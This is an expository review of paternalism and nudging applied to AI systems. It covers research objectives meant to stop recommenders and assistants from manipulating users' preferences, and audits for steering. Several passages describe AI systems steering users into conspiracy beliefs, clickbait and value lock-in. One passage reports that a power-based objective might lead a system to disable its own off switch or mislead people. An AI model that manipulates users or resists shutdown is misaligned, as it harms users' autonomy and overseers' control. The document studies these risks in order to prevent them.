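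A system that tracked someone's meals, sleep and moods for years might eventually predict her welfare better than she can. Better predictions would weaken Mill's utilitarian argument but not the argument from the value of choosing.

Joel Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism depends on whether a choice is voluntary. The soft view permits interference only with an action that the person did not choose "in a substantially voluntary way" (Arneson, 1998, *Paternalism*). Mill imagined a man about to step on to a damaged bridge. If nobody can make him understand the danger, a passer-by may hold him back to find out whether he knows about it. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him go, but a hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him.

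When Alice orders fast food, her assistant could follow the soft view by reminding her what she once asked for and why, then placing the order if she confirms it. Refusing outright would be hard paternalism towards most people, but it may not be paternalism at all in Alice's case, because she consented to the refusal in advance.

### Nudges and "as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a form of paternalism that avoids compulsion. They define a nudge as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein argue that since somebody has to arrange the food in some order, it may as well be one that helps people.

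Their standard is whether people are better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) takes this to mean that the person would be glad of her choice if she looked back on it with all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needed and no biases. This judgment is hypothetical, because nobody can put her in that state to ask her. She would also have to be glad that someone nudged her, so a nudge can fail the standard if she would rather make her own mistakes.

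Even in simple cases, whether influence is acceptable depends on disputed judgements about what is rational. Pettigrew describes a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and would pay £200 if nudged. He would prefer to keep the extra £60 because he cares little about his retired self. If caring so little is a bias, the idealised version of him lacks it and approves of the nudge. If it is simply his attitude to the future, the idealised version shares it and disapproves.

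Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied to Thaler and Sunstein in 2010 that leaving every option open is not enough, because a nudge that works through a flaw in someone's thinking still reduces her control over her own decision. In a later essay, Hausman added that people often have no stable ranking of the options and construct one when they have to choose, so there may be no "purified" preference for the nudger to serve.

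Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) argues that nudges do too little. She accepts the evidence that people choose badly and concludes that governments should sometimes forbid the bad option, such as cigarettes. A nudge leaves many people free to keep defeating their own aims. Conly's bans are meant to serve those same aims, so she disagrees with Thaler and Sunstein more about coercion than about what is good for people. Bans also have the merit of being known to everyone.

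### When the nudge changes the judge

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) argues that the standard in its title works best where people already know what they want and a nudge helps them get it. The standard can also handle failures of self-control. It becomes ambiguous where people would be content with any of several outcomes, or where the nudge produces the preference by which they later judge it.

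In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes the economist Robert Sugden, who discusses a patient called Thomas facing an optional operation. Thomas will be happy with his decision whichever way the doctor steers him. If we judge a nudge by his later happiness, any nudge that changes his decision makes him better off. Sugden doubts that Thomas has a hidden preference for the doctor to discover.

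The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised the problem in 2019 for experiences that transform a person's values. In *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025), they call the standard indeterminate for such choices because people might be happy either way. They allow that directly comparing how well the two lives go could settle the choice, although the lives may not be comparable.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, a woman prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges her into adopting. She bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so it is acceptable if only her later approval counts. Requiring her approval beforehand as well would rule it out, because she would have said no. But this stricter test fails in another of Pettigrew's cases. A man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value the first at only 12 and the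 second at 8. He favours adoption both before and after, yet it replaces a life he would have gone on valuing at 120 with one he values at 12.

Pettigrew proposes that a person should average the values that her present and future selves give to each life, weighting the selves as she sees fit within some moral limits. A nudge is legitimate if this average favours it both before and after. If the present self gets three times the weight of the future self, the man's average for parenthood is ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is below 120, so nobody may nudge him. The woman values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12 beforehand, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, her average is 38 for parenthood and 12 for childlessness, so the government may nudge her after all. By the author's calculation, the average before adoption favours the nudge as soon as her future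 self has more than a thirtieth of the weight.

The test protects Bob if we treat his scores for a single step as his view of a whole life. With three quarters of the weight on his natural self, exposure to conspiracy theories averages −50 and being left alone averages 10. But if the believer scored exposure above 340, exposure would have the higher average, so a system that makes its converts enthusiastic enough can still pass when it consults Bob beforehand. Pettigrew also concedes that many people have never decided how much their future selves should count.

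### Tests of how the influence works

Perhaps whether influence was acceptable depends on how the change came about rather than on the outcome. Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* takes this approach, arguing that people's values are malleable and can change legitimately or illegitimately. Ammann's criterion is roughly how far a person directs the change herself and could stop or redirect it along the way. For example, someone changes legitimately if she goes to concerts because she suspects that she is missing something and ends up loving jazz, but not if a cult drugs and pressures her into the same love of jazz.

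Ammann also thinks AI systems should not prevent legitimate change. An assistant that still refused Alice fast food ten years after she had thought the matter through would be holding her to preferences she no longer had.

In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation by whether a person is aware of an attempt to influence her and assents to it. She is persuaded if she knows about the attempt and meaningfully assents, coerced if she knows but doesn't assent, and manipulated only if she is to some degree unaware. They reject the broader view that all intentional influence is manipulative because it would also condemn useful teaching programs.

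This makes openness the natural first test, but people can know more or less about how they are being influenced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes seeing that the fruit is at eye level, knowing why somebody put it there, and knowing the quirk of attention that makes the placement work. Telling people about an influence may not make it much less effective. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default was just as effective after researchers had told people about it.

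Yet openness isn't sufficient. A government could announce that it was going to broadcast subliminal messages about health, and the messages would still bypass people's judgement. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that fails in some cases. Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can predispose them to say yes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* instead uses shifts in users' beliefs to evaluate an interface that discloses manipulation as it happens.

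Consent seems to settle more cases, though not all of them. If someone asks a recommender to get her interested in mathematics, she can hardly complain when it does. But Alice consented to refusals and later withdrew her consent, and a consent test doesn't settle which decision stands. Consent also means little when the person doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. And influence is sometimes acceptable without consent, as with the man on the bridge.

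Under another test, influence is acceptable if it gives a person reasons and she acts because of them. The cafeteria fails this test, because being at eye level is no reason to eat something. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body also fail, because they give most smokers no new information, though few people would call them manipulative. Selective use of the truth can pass, however, such as telling a friend about some real recent crashes to keep her off a plane.

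Requiring influence to be reversible fits Ammann's idea that people should be able to correct their course. Bob's conversion passes this test because he recovers his old views whenever the system pauses, but as a believer he will never ask it to pause. The test therefore doesn't protect people who no longer want to reverse the change. It is also too strict, because it rules out irreversible changes that nobody has reason to undo, such as learning to read.

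Later endorsement is the weakest of these tests, because the influence can itself produce it. Bob approves of his conversion because of opinions it gave him. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown that "I'll be glad I did it" is bad reasoning even when it is true. In Pettigrew's version of one of her cases, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty, but the danger will have passed in three months. She ought to wait, even though if she conceives now she will love that child and be glad she didn't have a different one later.

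The same problem affects measurement. When Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for users whose values the chatbot had distorted, they told the rating model to look for later discomfort, such as a user feeling "talked into" a moral position. If the user didn't connect her regret to something the chatbot had said or done, the model was to answer "no" or "unknown". This guards against blaming the chatbot for ordinary changes of mind. But the search would miss a user whom the chatbot had changed so thoroughly that she never regretted the change.

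Later approval is still good evidence when the influence didn't shape it. A driver might brake at a warning, see the other car and be grateful, but she is judging the warning by the same wish to stay alive that she had before. For other cases, Carroll and colleagues suggest also asking people in advance, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. Influence that hasn't begun can't have shaped their answers. People may answer without knowing enough, as the childless woman perhaps did, and platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers. Even so, the earlier judgement is usually the safer guide.

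### The trustee, the planner and the doctor

The table applies the five tests to three cases from earlier sections.

| Test | Trustee who repays generously | Planner who excludes and readmits | Doctor who stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Investors see the repayments but not their purpose | Players see that they get nothing but not why | Only if the patient knows the doctor's rule |
| Consent | To the game, but not to the steering | To the game, but not to exclusion | Yes, if she asked not to know |
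| Appeal to reasons | A real reason to invest, but a misleading one | Little, since it sometimes excluded people who had just returned a lot | None |
| Reversibility | The investor can stop investing | Only the planner can let a player back in | She can still ask, if there is time |
| Later endorsement | The researchers reported none | Players preferred a simple rule they understood | Worth little if she never learns the truth |

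FAIR, the equalising trustee, does better than the table suggests. Dworkin mentions a more probing form of the openness test, which is whether the person would reject the influence if she knew about it, and whether it would then stop working. If FAIR announced at the start that it meant to leave both players with equal earnings, an investor would still have a reason to trust it, because an equal split leaves her better off than keeping her money if she hands over more than half of it. MAX would lose most of its investors if it announced its aim.

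Paternalism is mostly the wrong charge against the planner, because it shut people out for the sake of the group's earnings rather than for their own good. An empty pool hurts everyone who has been returning money, so even Mill could have allowed some exclusion. But the players had no explanation and no say. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) calls a system safe but not legitimate if it allocates resources without discrimination but the people affected never had a voice in its goal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise holds that a system can improve outcomes and still be illegitimate if those subject to it don't regard its rule as rightful. But acceptance alone is a risky standard, because designers can train a planner to win it, much as they trained one to win votes.

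The doctor's case shows that paternalism doesn't require influence. Compared with doing nothing, the doctor's silence doesn't change the patient's beliefs. But Dworkin's definition covers omissions, and he counts withholding information that someone has a right to as a clear case of interference. A rule that forbade only influence would allow such withholding. If the patient asked not to be told, Dworkin's second condition isn't met and the silence isn't paternalistic.

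Silence is even the more reversible choice, since the doctor can still tell her next week but can't take the news back once she has heard it. But if the illness is treatable only when caught early, next week may be too late. Lying to her is harder to defend than either telling her or staying silent, because it also takes away her chance to learn the truth by asking. Dworkin's most difficult case is the placebo, where the doctor misleads the patient about an inert pill and she is better off for taking it. He concludes that something important to her autonomy is lost, and that defenders of such lies must show that the benefit outweighs the loss.

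### Flourishing as an aim

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to train AI systems to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm. They warn that a system with hidden values could push users towards those values and pass this off as benevolence. Their safeguard is consent, which separates "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help bring her actions into line with her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets or enforces the goals. They compare consented guidance to the help of a lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves the final decision to her.

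This suits Alice's first request very well, but it doesn't settle how to handle her second. Laukkonen and colleagues want models that can, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. Someone still has to decide whether an order for fast food is a passing impulse or a change of mind. Laukkonen and colleagues leave the central questions open, including when a system may resist what a person says she wants and who has the standing to define flourishing, and they deny that these questions have purely technical answers.

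Some of the measures they suggest would create new incentives to influence people. They propose treating an increase in a user's sense of autonomy and a shift from impulsive to reflective desires as early signs of flourishing. A system trained on the first measure could score well by making people feel free, whether or not they were. One trained on the second would be rewarded directly for changing what people want. People might welcome the change, as they might welcome a good teacher's influence, but the measure wouldn't show whether they had agreed to it. Another proposal, which is harder to game, counts it as a success when the system helps a user finish a task while building the skills she needs to do it alone. Designers can check whether she has those skills by taking the system away.

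They would also let communities and individual users choose among systems with different values, so the man who repairs clocks could pick an assistant that leaves him alone. Here they draw on Sunstein, who wants AI in liberal democracies to preserve freedom of choice and avoid "silent paternalism". But Li warns, following Edelman and colleagues, that superficial preferences may come from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. For example, someone who has used a flattering assistant for years may well choose another like it.

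## Objectives designed to remove the reward for influence

Designers who can't write a test of acceptable influence into a program's score can still try to stop the score from rewarding influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, using a model in which Bob has a separate evaluation for each state of mind. Two of the objectives reward converting him. One scores each step as it happens, and the other lets his final self judge. The other six are possible repairs. Someone, usually the designers, still has to decide whose evaluation counts or what would have happened without the system.

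### Shorter horizons

The simplest fix is to have the system optimise over fewer steps. At the extreme, it maximises only R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the person's evaluation of the present step. This protects Bob in his natural state, because he scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and the later gains don't count. But if he is already a believer, he scores exposure at +100, so the system exposes him to them.

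A short horizon makes the problem worse when influence raises the reward at once and does its damage later, as clickbait does. In an invented example, a trusting reader scores ordinary news at 6 and a clickbait headline at 8. Clickbait destroys her trust, after which she scores everything at 3. A site that looks one step ahead serves clickbait immediately and collects 8 + 9 × 3 = 35 over ten visits. A site that plans for all ten visits serves news nine times and clickbait on the last visit, collecting 9 × 6 + 8 = 62. Carroll and colleagues also find clickbait at the end in their own version. To avoid it, the site would have to keep planning ten visits ahead, so that it never reached the last one.

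Shortening the horizon discourages slow influence, but different kinds of influence take different amounts of time, so no single horizon removes the incentive for all of them. A short horizon also rules out useful work, such as teaching anything that takes several lessons. Whoever sets the horizon decides which later harms and benefits to ignore, even if they consider the choice technical.

### Scoring by the initial self

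Another fix is to score everything by the person's initial preferences, so that the system maximises the sum of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Her later preferences don't affect the score, so the system seems to gain no reward by changing them.

This protects Bob only if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a believer and recovers by chance, the system shows him more conspiracy theories to make him believe again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose designers learn a client's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits even if he had been about to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because a locked-in client may repeat his earlier answer.

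Lock-in can require active interference. In the soup-making game, the player at first enjoys only delivering soups, but she would come to enjoy carrying onions if she tried it. She would then want to divide the work in a way that her initial self would score lower. A robot scored by her initial self therefore has a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would help the cooking.

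An objective that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also reward changing those preferences. Parfit's would-be poet, whom Carroll and colleagues call Derek, does nothing about his ambition until his AI assistant encourages him. The assistant does so because Derek initially scores a poet's life highly. Once he is a poet, he scores every step at −10, but only his initial scores count, so the best policy is to keep encouraging him however miserable he becomes.

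In a smaller example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self scores this at 0, compared with −1 before. His new self, anxious and still one unit short of his target, scores it at −5.

Designers who use this objective treat the preferences they happened to measure first as authoritative. That is easy to defend for Alice, who was thinking about her health when she asked for help, but harder for someone who signed up during a bad week.

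### Following the natural course

To avoid lock-in, designers could let a person's evaluations change as they would have changed anyway. Each step's score is then

Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The person she would have become by step t judges that step, and if she could have become several different people, the formula averages their judgements. Suppose a boy of 15 loves prank videos and would have outgrown them by 20. His initial self would keep the pranks coming, but this objective stops rewarding them when he would have lost interest.

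The natural course isn't always a good one. If the boy would have drifted into gambling by himself, the objective judges his life by the gambler's preferences. It also gives a system no credit for improving someone's values beyond what they would have been. It doesn't help Derek either, because he would have gone on dreaming if left alone, and his life as a poet is still judged by the dreamer's preferences. The news reader would have stayed trusting, and her trusting self scores every clickbait headline at 8, so the site shows her only clickbait. Designers who choose this objective treat the course a life would take without the system as a good guide, although friends, advertisers and other websites have all shaped it.

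A stricter rule forbids influence altogether. The system may maximise the person's evaluations as they happen, but only with policies that don't alter how her state of mind would have changed, so that P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀). This stops the assistant from making Derek a poet and the recommender from converting Bob. But it also stops a tutor from teaching fractions, if knowledge counts as part of the pupil's state of mind, and a music service from playing a song that slightly changes a listener's taste. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. Designers could permit small changes, but they would then have to say how small, and which kinds matter.

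### One chosen self, or all of them

If designers are sure which self is right, they can let that self, θ\*, score every step. Choosing natural Bob and energetic Diana gives the answer many people want in both cases. But for an open-ended service such as social media, designers would have to make this choice for every hobby, travel interest and political party the service might affect. Choosing the right self also doesn't guarantee that the person stays that way. For example, if the dreaming Derek is the judge, the assistant turns him into the Derek who hates poetry.

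Some proposals use the preferences of an idealised version of the person. Carroll and colleagues cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested in 2004 using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Designers would then have to rely on their own theory of what such a person would want.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total when self θ scores every step under policy π. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

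EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every self θ that the person could become.

Doing nothing always meets this condition. The system then picks a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that meet it, meaning no other qualifying policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

Suppose the system can also show Bob gardening programmes, which don't affect his views. Natural Bob scores them at 20, and the believer scores them at −50. Both prefer them to doing nothing, which they score at 10 and −100, so the system can show him gardening programmes and has no reason to do nothing. Without an option like this, natural Bob prefers inaction to any exposure, and inaction is the only policy that qualifies. The same is true for Diana and her trainer.

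ParetoUD is mostly too cautious, but it can also be too permissive. Because it compares totals, enough gardening programmes can offset a conspiracy video that natural Bob would hate. By the author's calculation, eleven programmes and one video give him 11 × 20 − 100 = 120, the same as doing nothing for twelve steps, so the condition allows the video. In the water example, ParetoUD recommends making the man anxious, because each of his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one. Each self's own anxiety is the same on both sides of its comparison and cancels out, so the harm of becoming more anxious is never counted.

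The condition also gives a veto to selves that would exist only if the system created them, such as Bob the believer, and it assumes that life without the system is the fair point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy meets the condition, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

The table shows the best policy under each rule in four of their examples, with Bob starting in his natural state and Diana starting tired.

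| Rule | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Serve clickbait | Leave her alone | Which later effects to ignore |
| Initial self judges | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Serve clickbait | Leave her alone | Whether the first self measured should rule the later ones |
| Natural course judges | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Serve clickbait | Leave her alone | Whether undisturbed change is a good guide |
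| No influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Serve news | Leave her alone | Whether any influence is worth having |
| One chosen self judges | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Serve news | Leave her alone | Whether every possible self deserves a veto |

Forbidding influence and applying ParetoUD lead to the same behaviour in all four cases. Both avoid the outcomes most people would object to, but they also leave Diana on the sofa. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, because people manage to help each other without a settled theory of changing selves.

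### Ignoring gains that come through people

In a *path-specific objective*, Farquhar and colleagues change which effects of an action count toward its reward, rather than who judges them. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, as people's preferences are. To score an action a, designers pick a default action ā and work out Z_ā, how the delicate part would develop after ā. They then calculate the reward from a as if the delicate part had followed Z_ā. Gains that come through changes in the delicate part therefore don't count, while other gains count as usual.

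In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. Going the long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. Pushing him into the river earns nothing in itself, but it clears the way, so an ordinary learner pushes him in and gets the 10. With a path-specific objective, designers calculate the rewards as if he were still on the path. The short way is then worth nothing, and the robot goes the long way round. If he ends up in the river by accident, the next calculation starts from there and the robot takes the short way. The objective wouldn't reward pulling him out, because it gives no reward for moving him in either direction.

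In a case this simple, designers could just penalise the push. Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for things like preferences, where nobody can specify which changes to penalise.

Designers can define the default course by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule about how people usually change, or by assuming that nothing changes after the present moment. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. Each slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But the drift continued, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. A real recommender might have a similar problem if the articles that best matched someone's present views also happened to radicalise her.

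Experiments alone can't establish what the default course would have been over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. Someone worried about services that keep people involved might want to protect loyalty too.

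The method also removes incentives for good influence. A tutor whose objective treats a pupil's knowledge as delicate gains nothing by teaching her. Suppose an equalising trustee like FAIR treats the investor's trust as delicate, and the investor would hand over 2 units in each of the ten rounds if she got nothing back. The trustee has no reason to encourage her to invest more, so it returns nothing. By the author's calculation, she ends with 180 units and the trustee with 60, although full trust and an even split would have given them 300 each.

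### Penalising estimated changes in taste

Designers can also leave the reward for influence in place and add a penalty to the score to counter it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before releasing a new recommender, a company estimate how it would change users' tastes. The company trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how users' tastes would develop under the new recommender.

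To judge the changes, the researchers name a few that they are willing to trust, which they call *safe shifts*. One is no change at all. Another is the change a user would undergo if she saw random recommendations, an approximation to having no recommender. The penalised objective scores each item that a user chooses three times:

r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ).

Here r(uₜ) is the item's value given her tastes at the time, r(u₀) its value given her original tastes, and r(uₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ) its value given the tastes she would have had after random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the original and random-recommendation tastes count. A recommender that changes her tastes and then satisfies them scores high on the first term but usually low on the other two.

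Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, for whom some tastes were easier to satisfy than others. Without the penalty, a recommender trained over a long horizon drove nearly all users to the same tastes. The table gives average scores over a whole run, with the totals as published.

| Whose tastes score the choices | One-step horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
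|---|---|---|---|
| Users as they became | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they began | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

With the penalty, tastes stayed closer to the safe shifts. The total also rose, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it, so the rise shows that the training worked but doesn't establish that users were better off. The score judged by the tastes users came to have, which stands for engagement, fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

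The recommenders in the table learned by interacting directly with the simulated users. When the researchers instead trained them on the estimated model of those users, as a company would have to, the penalised version still reached a total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17 but ranked the two correctly.

No real people took part, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting where a long horizon would reward manipulation. They also assumed they knew roughly how tastes lead to choices. The penalty also applies to harmless and welcome changes unless someone has listed them as safe. The company that writes the list and sets the weights may have a financial reason to keep both lenient.

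### Counting what people are able to do

Another approach leaves people's actual wants out of the score. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, score a system on how many goals people *could* reach. For each person they calculate

X = Σ_g V(g)²,

where V(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she tried. Squaring favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, and someone who can choose between two coin tosses, which between them have four possible outcomes, has an X of 4 × (½)² = 1.

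Soothing Alice would not raise the score under this objective, because a healthy life counts among the goals she could reach whether or not she still wants it. Persuading Elster's fox that the grapes are sour would not raise the score either, and taking them out of his reach would lower it.

In a small grid world, a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, a program learned, without being given her goal, to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

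Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the objective can still reward influencing people. A system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs help them coordinate. It might disable its own off switch if it calculates that people can achieve more with its help. It might become more powerful than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure all these effects are bad, since each occurs only when it increases people's power overall, but they suggest an extra penalty for misleading people about each other.

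The count also depends on how designers divide the world into goals. If buying each brand of breakfast cereal is a separate goal, opening a supermarket could add more to a person's power than letting her leave town. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing what any individual wants, but designers still have to decide which possible goals to include and how finely to divide them.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

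Giving one person more options can take options from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a simulation to study an assistant that helps a user while a bystander shares the same space. It counts the bystander as disempowered if she has less control over the next few steps than she would under a reference policy. Disempowerment can arise even in this simple setting, where the people don't adapt to what the assistant does. As a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot might clear its user's aisle by stacking the boxes in a colleague's.

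Heitzig and Potham's objective adds up 1/X over all the people affected and rewards a smaller sum, so options count for more when they go to someone who has few. Reducing a person from two certain options to one raises her term from ½ to 1. Another person who already has two or more options contributes at most ½, so no gain to that person alone can make up for the loss, but gains to several people can. For example, raising two others from two options to eight each lowers the sum by 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 added by the first person's loss.

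Designers could instead require that no person end up worse off, much as ParetoUD requires that none of one person's possible selves end up worse off. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) estimate what is lost by requiring this in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. In their model, an algorithm cuts a long list of items to a short one, and a person picks from it, sometimes misjudging which item she would like best. The same algorithm serves people with different tastes, and it achieves *uplift* if every type of person does better on average than she would by choosing alone.

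If 99% of users have one set of tastes and 1% have the opposite, the algorithm with the highest total welfare serves the majority and hurts the minority. Requiring uplift lowers the highest total welfare possible. In a simulation with six items, the largest drop was from 0.989 to 0.954, about 3.5%, and it occurred when most people had similar tastes. That is a small loss in exchange for protecting everyone, although the simulation involved small differences in taste and people whose tastes never changed.

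Sometimes no algorithm can achieve uplift, for instance when people's favourite items are too varied to fit on the short list. Song and colleagues also prove that deciding whether uplift is possible is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. A little randomness can help by occasionally putting a minority's favourite on the list, where everyone else can usually ignore it. But someone first has to divide people into types, and if a type contains people with different needs, its average can rise while some of its members end up worse off.

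### Auditing behaviour for signs of steering

Someone outside a company may have no access to the objective, but can look for signs of steering in what people do. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes an audit based on records of people's choices and rewards. The auditor fits a neural network with only four internal units to each user's record, then finds the network's *fixed point*, the leaning at which it settles if the same event keeps recurring, such as choosing an option and getting nothing. If a user's fixed point lies outside the range found among people nobody has steered, the auditor flags it.

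George and colleagues tried this kind of audit on two laboratory tasks in which a program arranged rewards to steer people. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, as in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment with the squares. In the other, they had to respond to some signals and not others. The fixed point after an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, so people's underlying leaning had reversed. Unlike the filter that checked the chatbot's conversations one at a time, this kind of audit examines the pattern over many choices, so it might catch steering that no single exchange reveals.

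These tasks involve repeated choices between two options, which are far simpler than months of conversation, and their programs were built to steer people. Influence from an objective meant to benefit users might be harder to detect. The audit also needs records of unsteered people for comparison, which may not exist for a service that has always personalised what its users see. If the people in the comparison group have been steered too, steering will appear normal in the audit.

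An unusual fixed point doesn't show that anyone did something wrong. Diana's record might change as sharply as an addicted gambler's, so an auditor would have to find out what changed each of them and whether they agreed to it.

George and colleagues also found that a person's fixed point beforehand correlated at −0.60 with how easily the program steered her. The 36% who resisted were nearly indifferent between the options at the start. The correlation leaves most of the variation between people unexplained, but it could still help an auditor decide whom to protect, or help a company with the same records decide whom to target.
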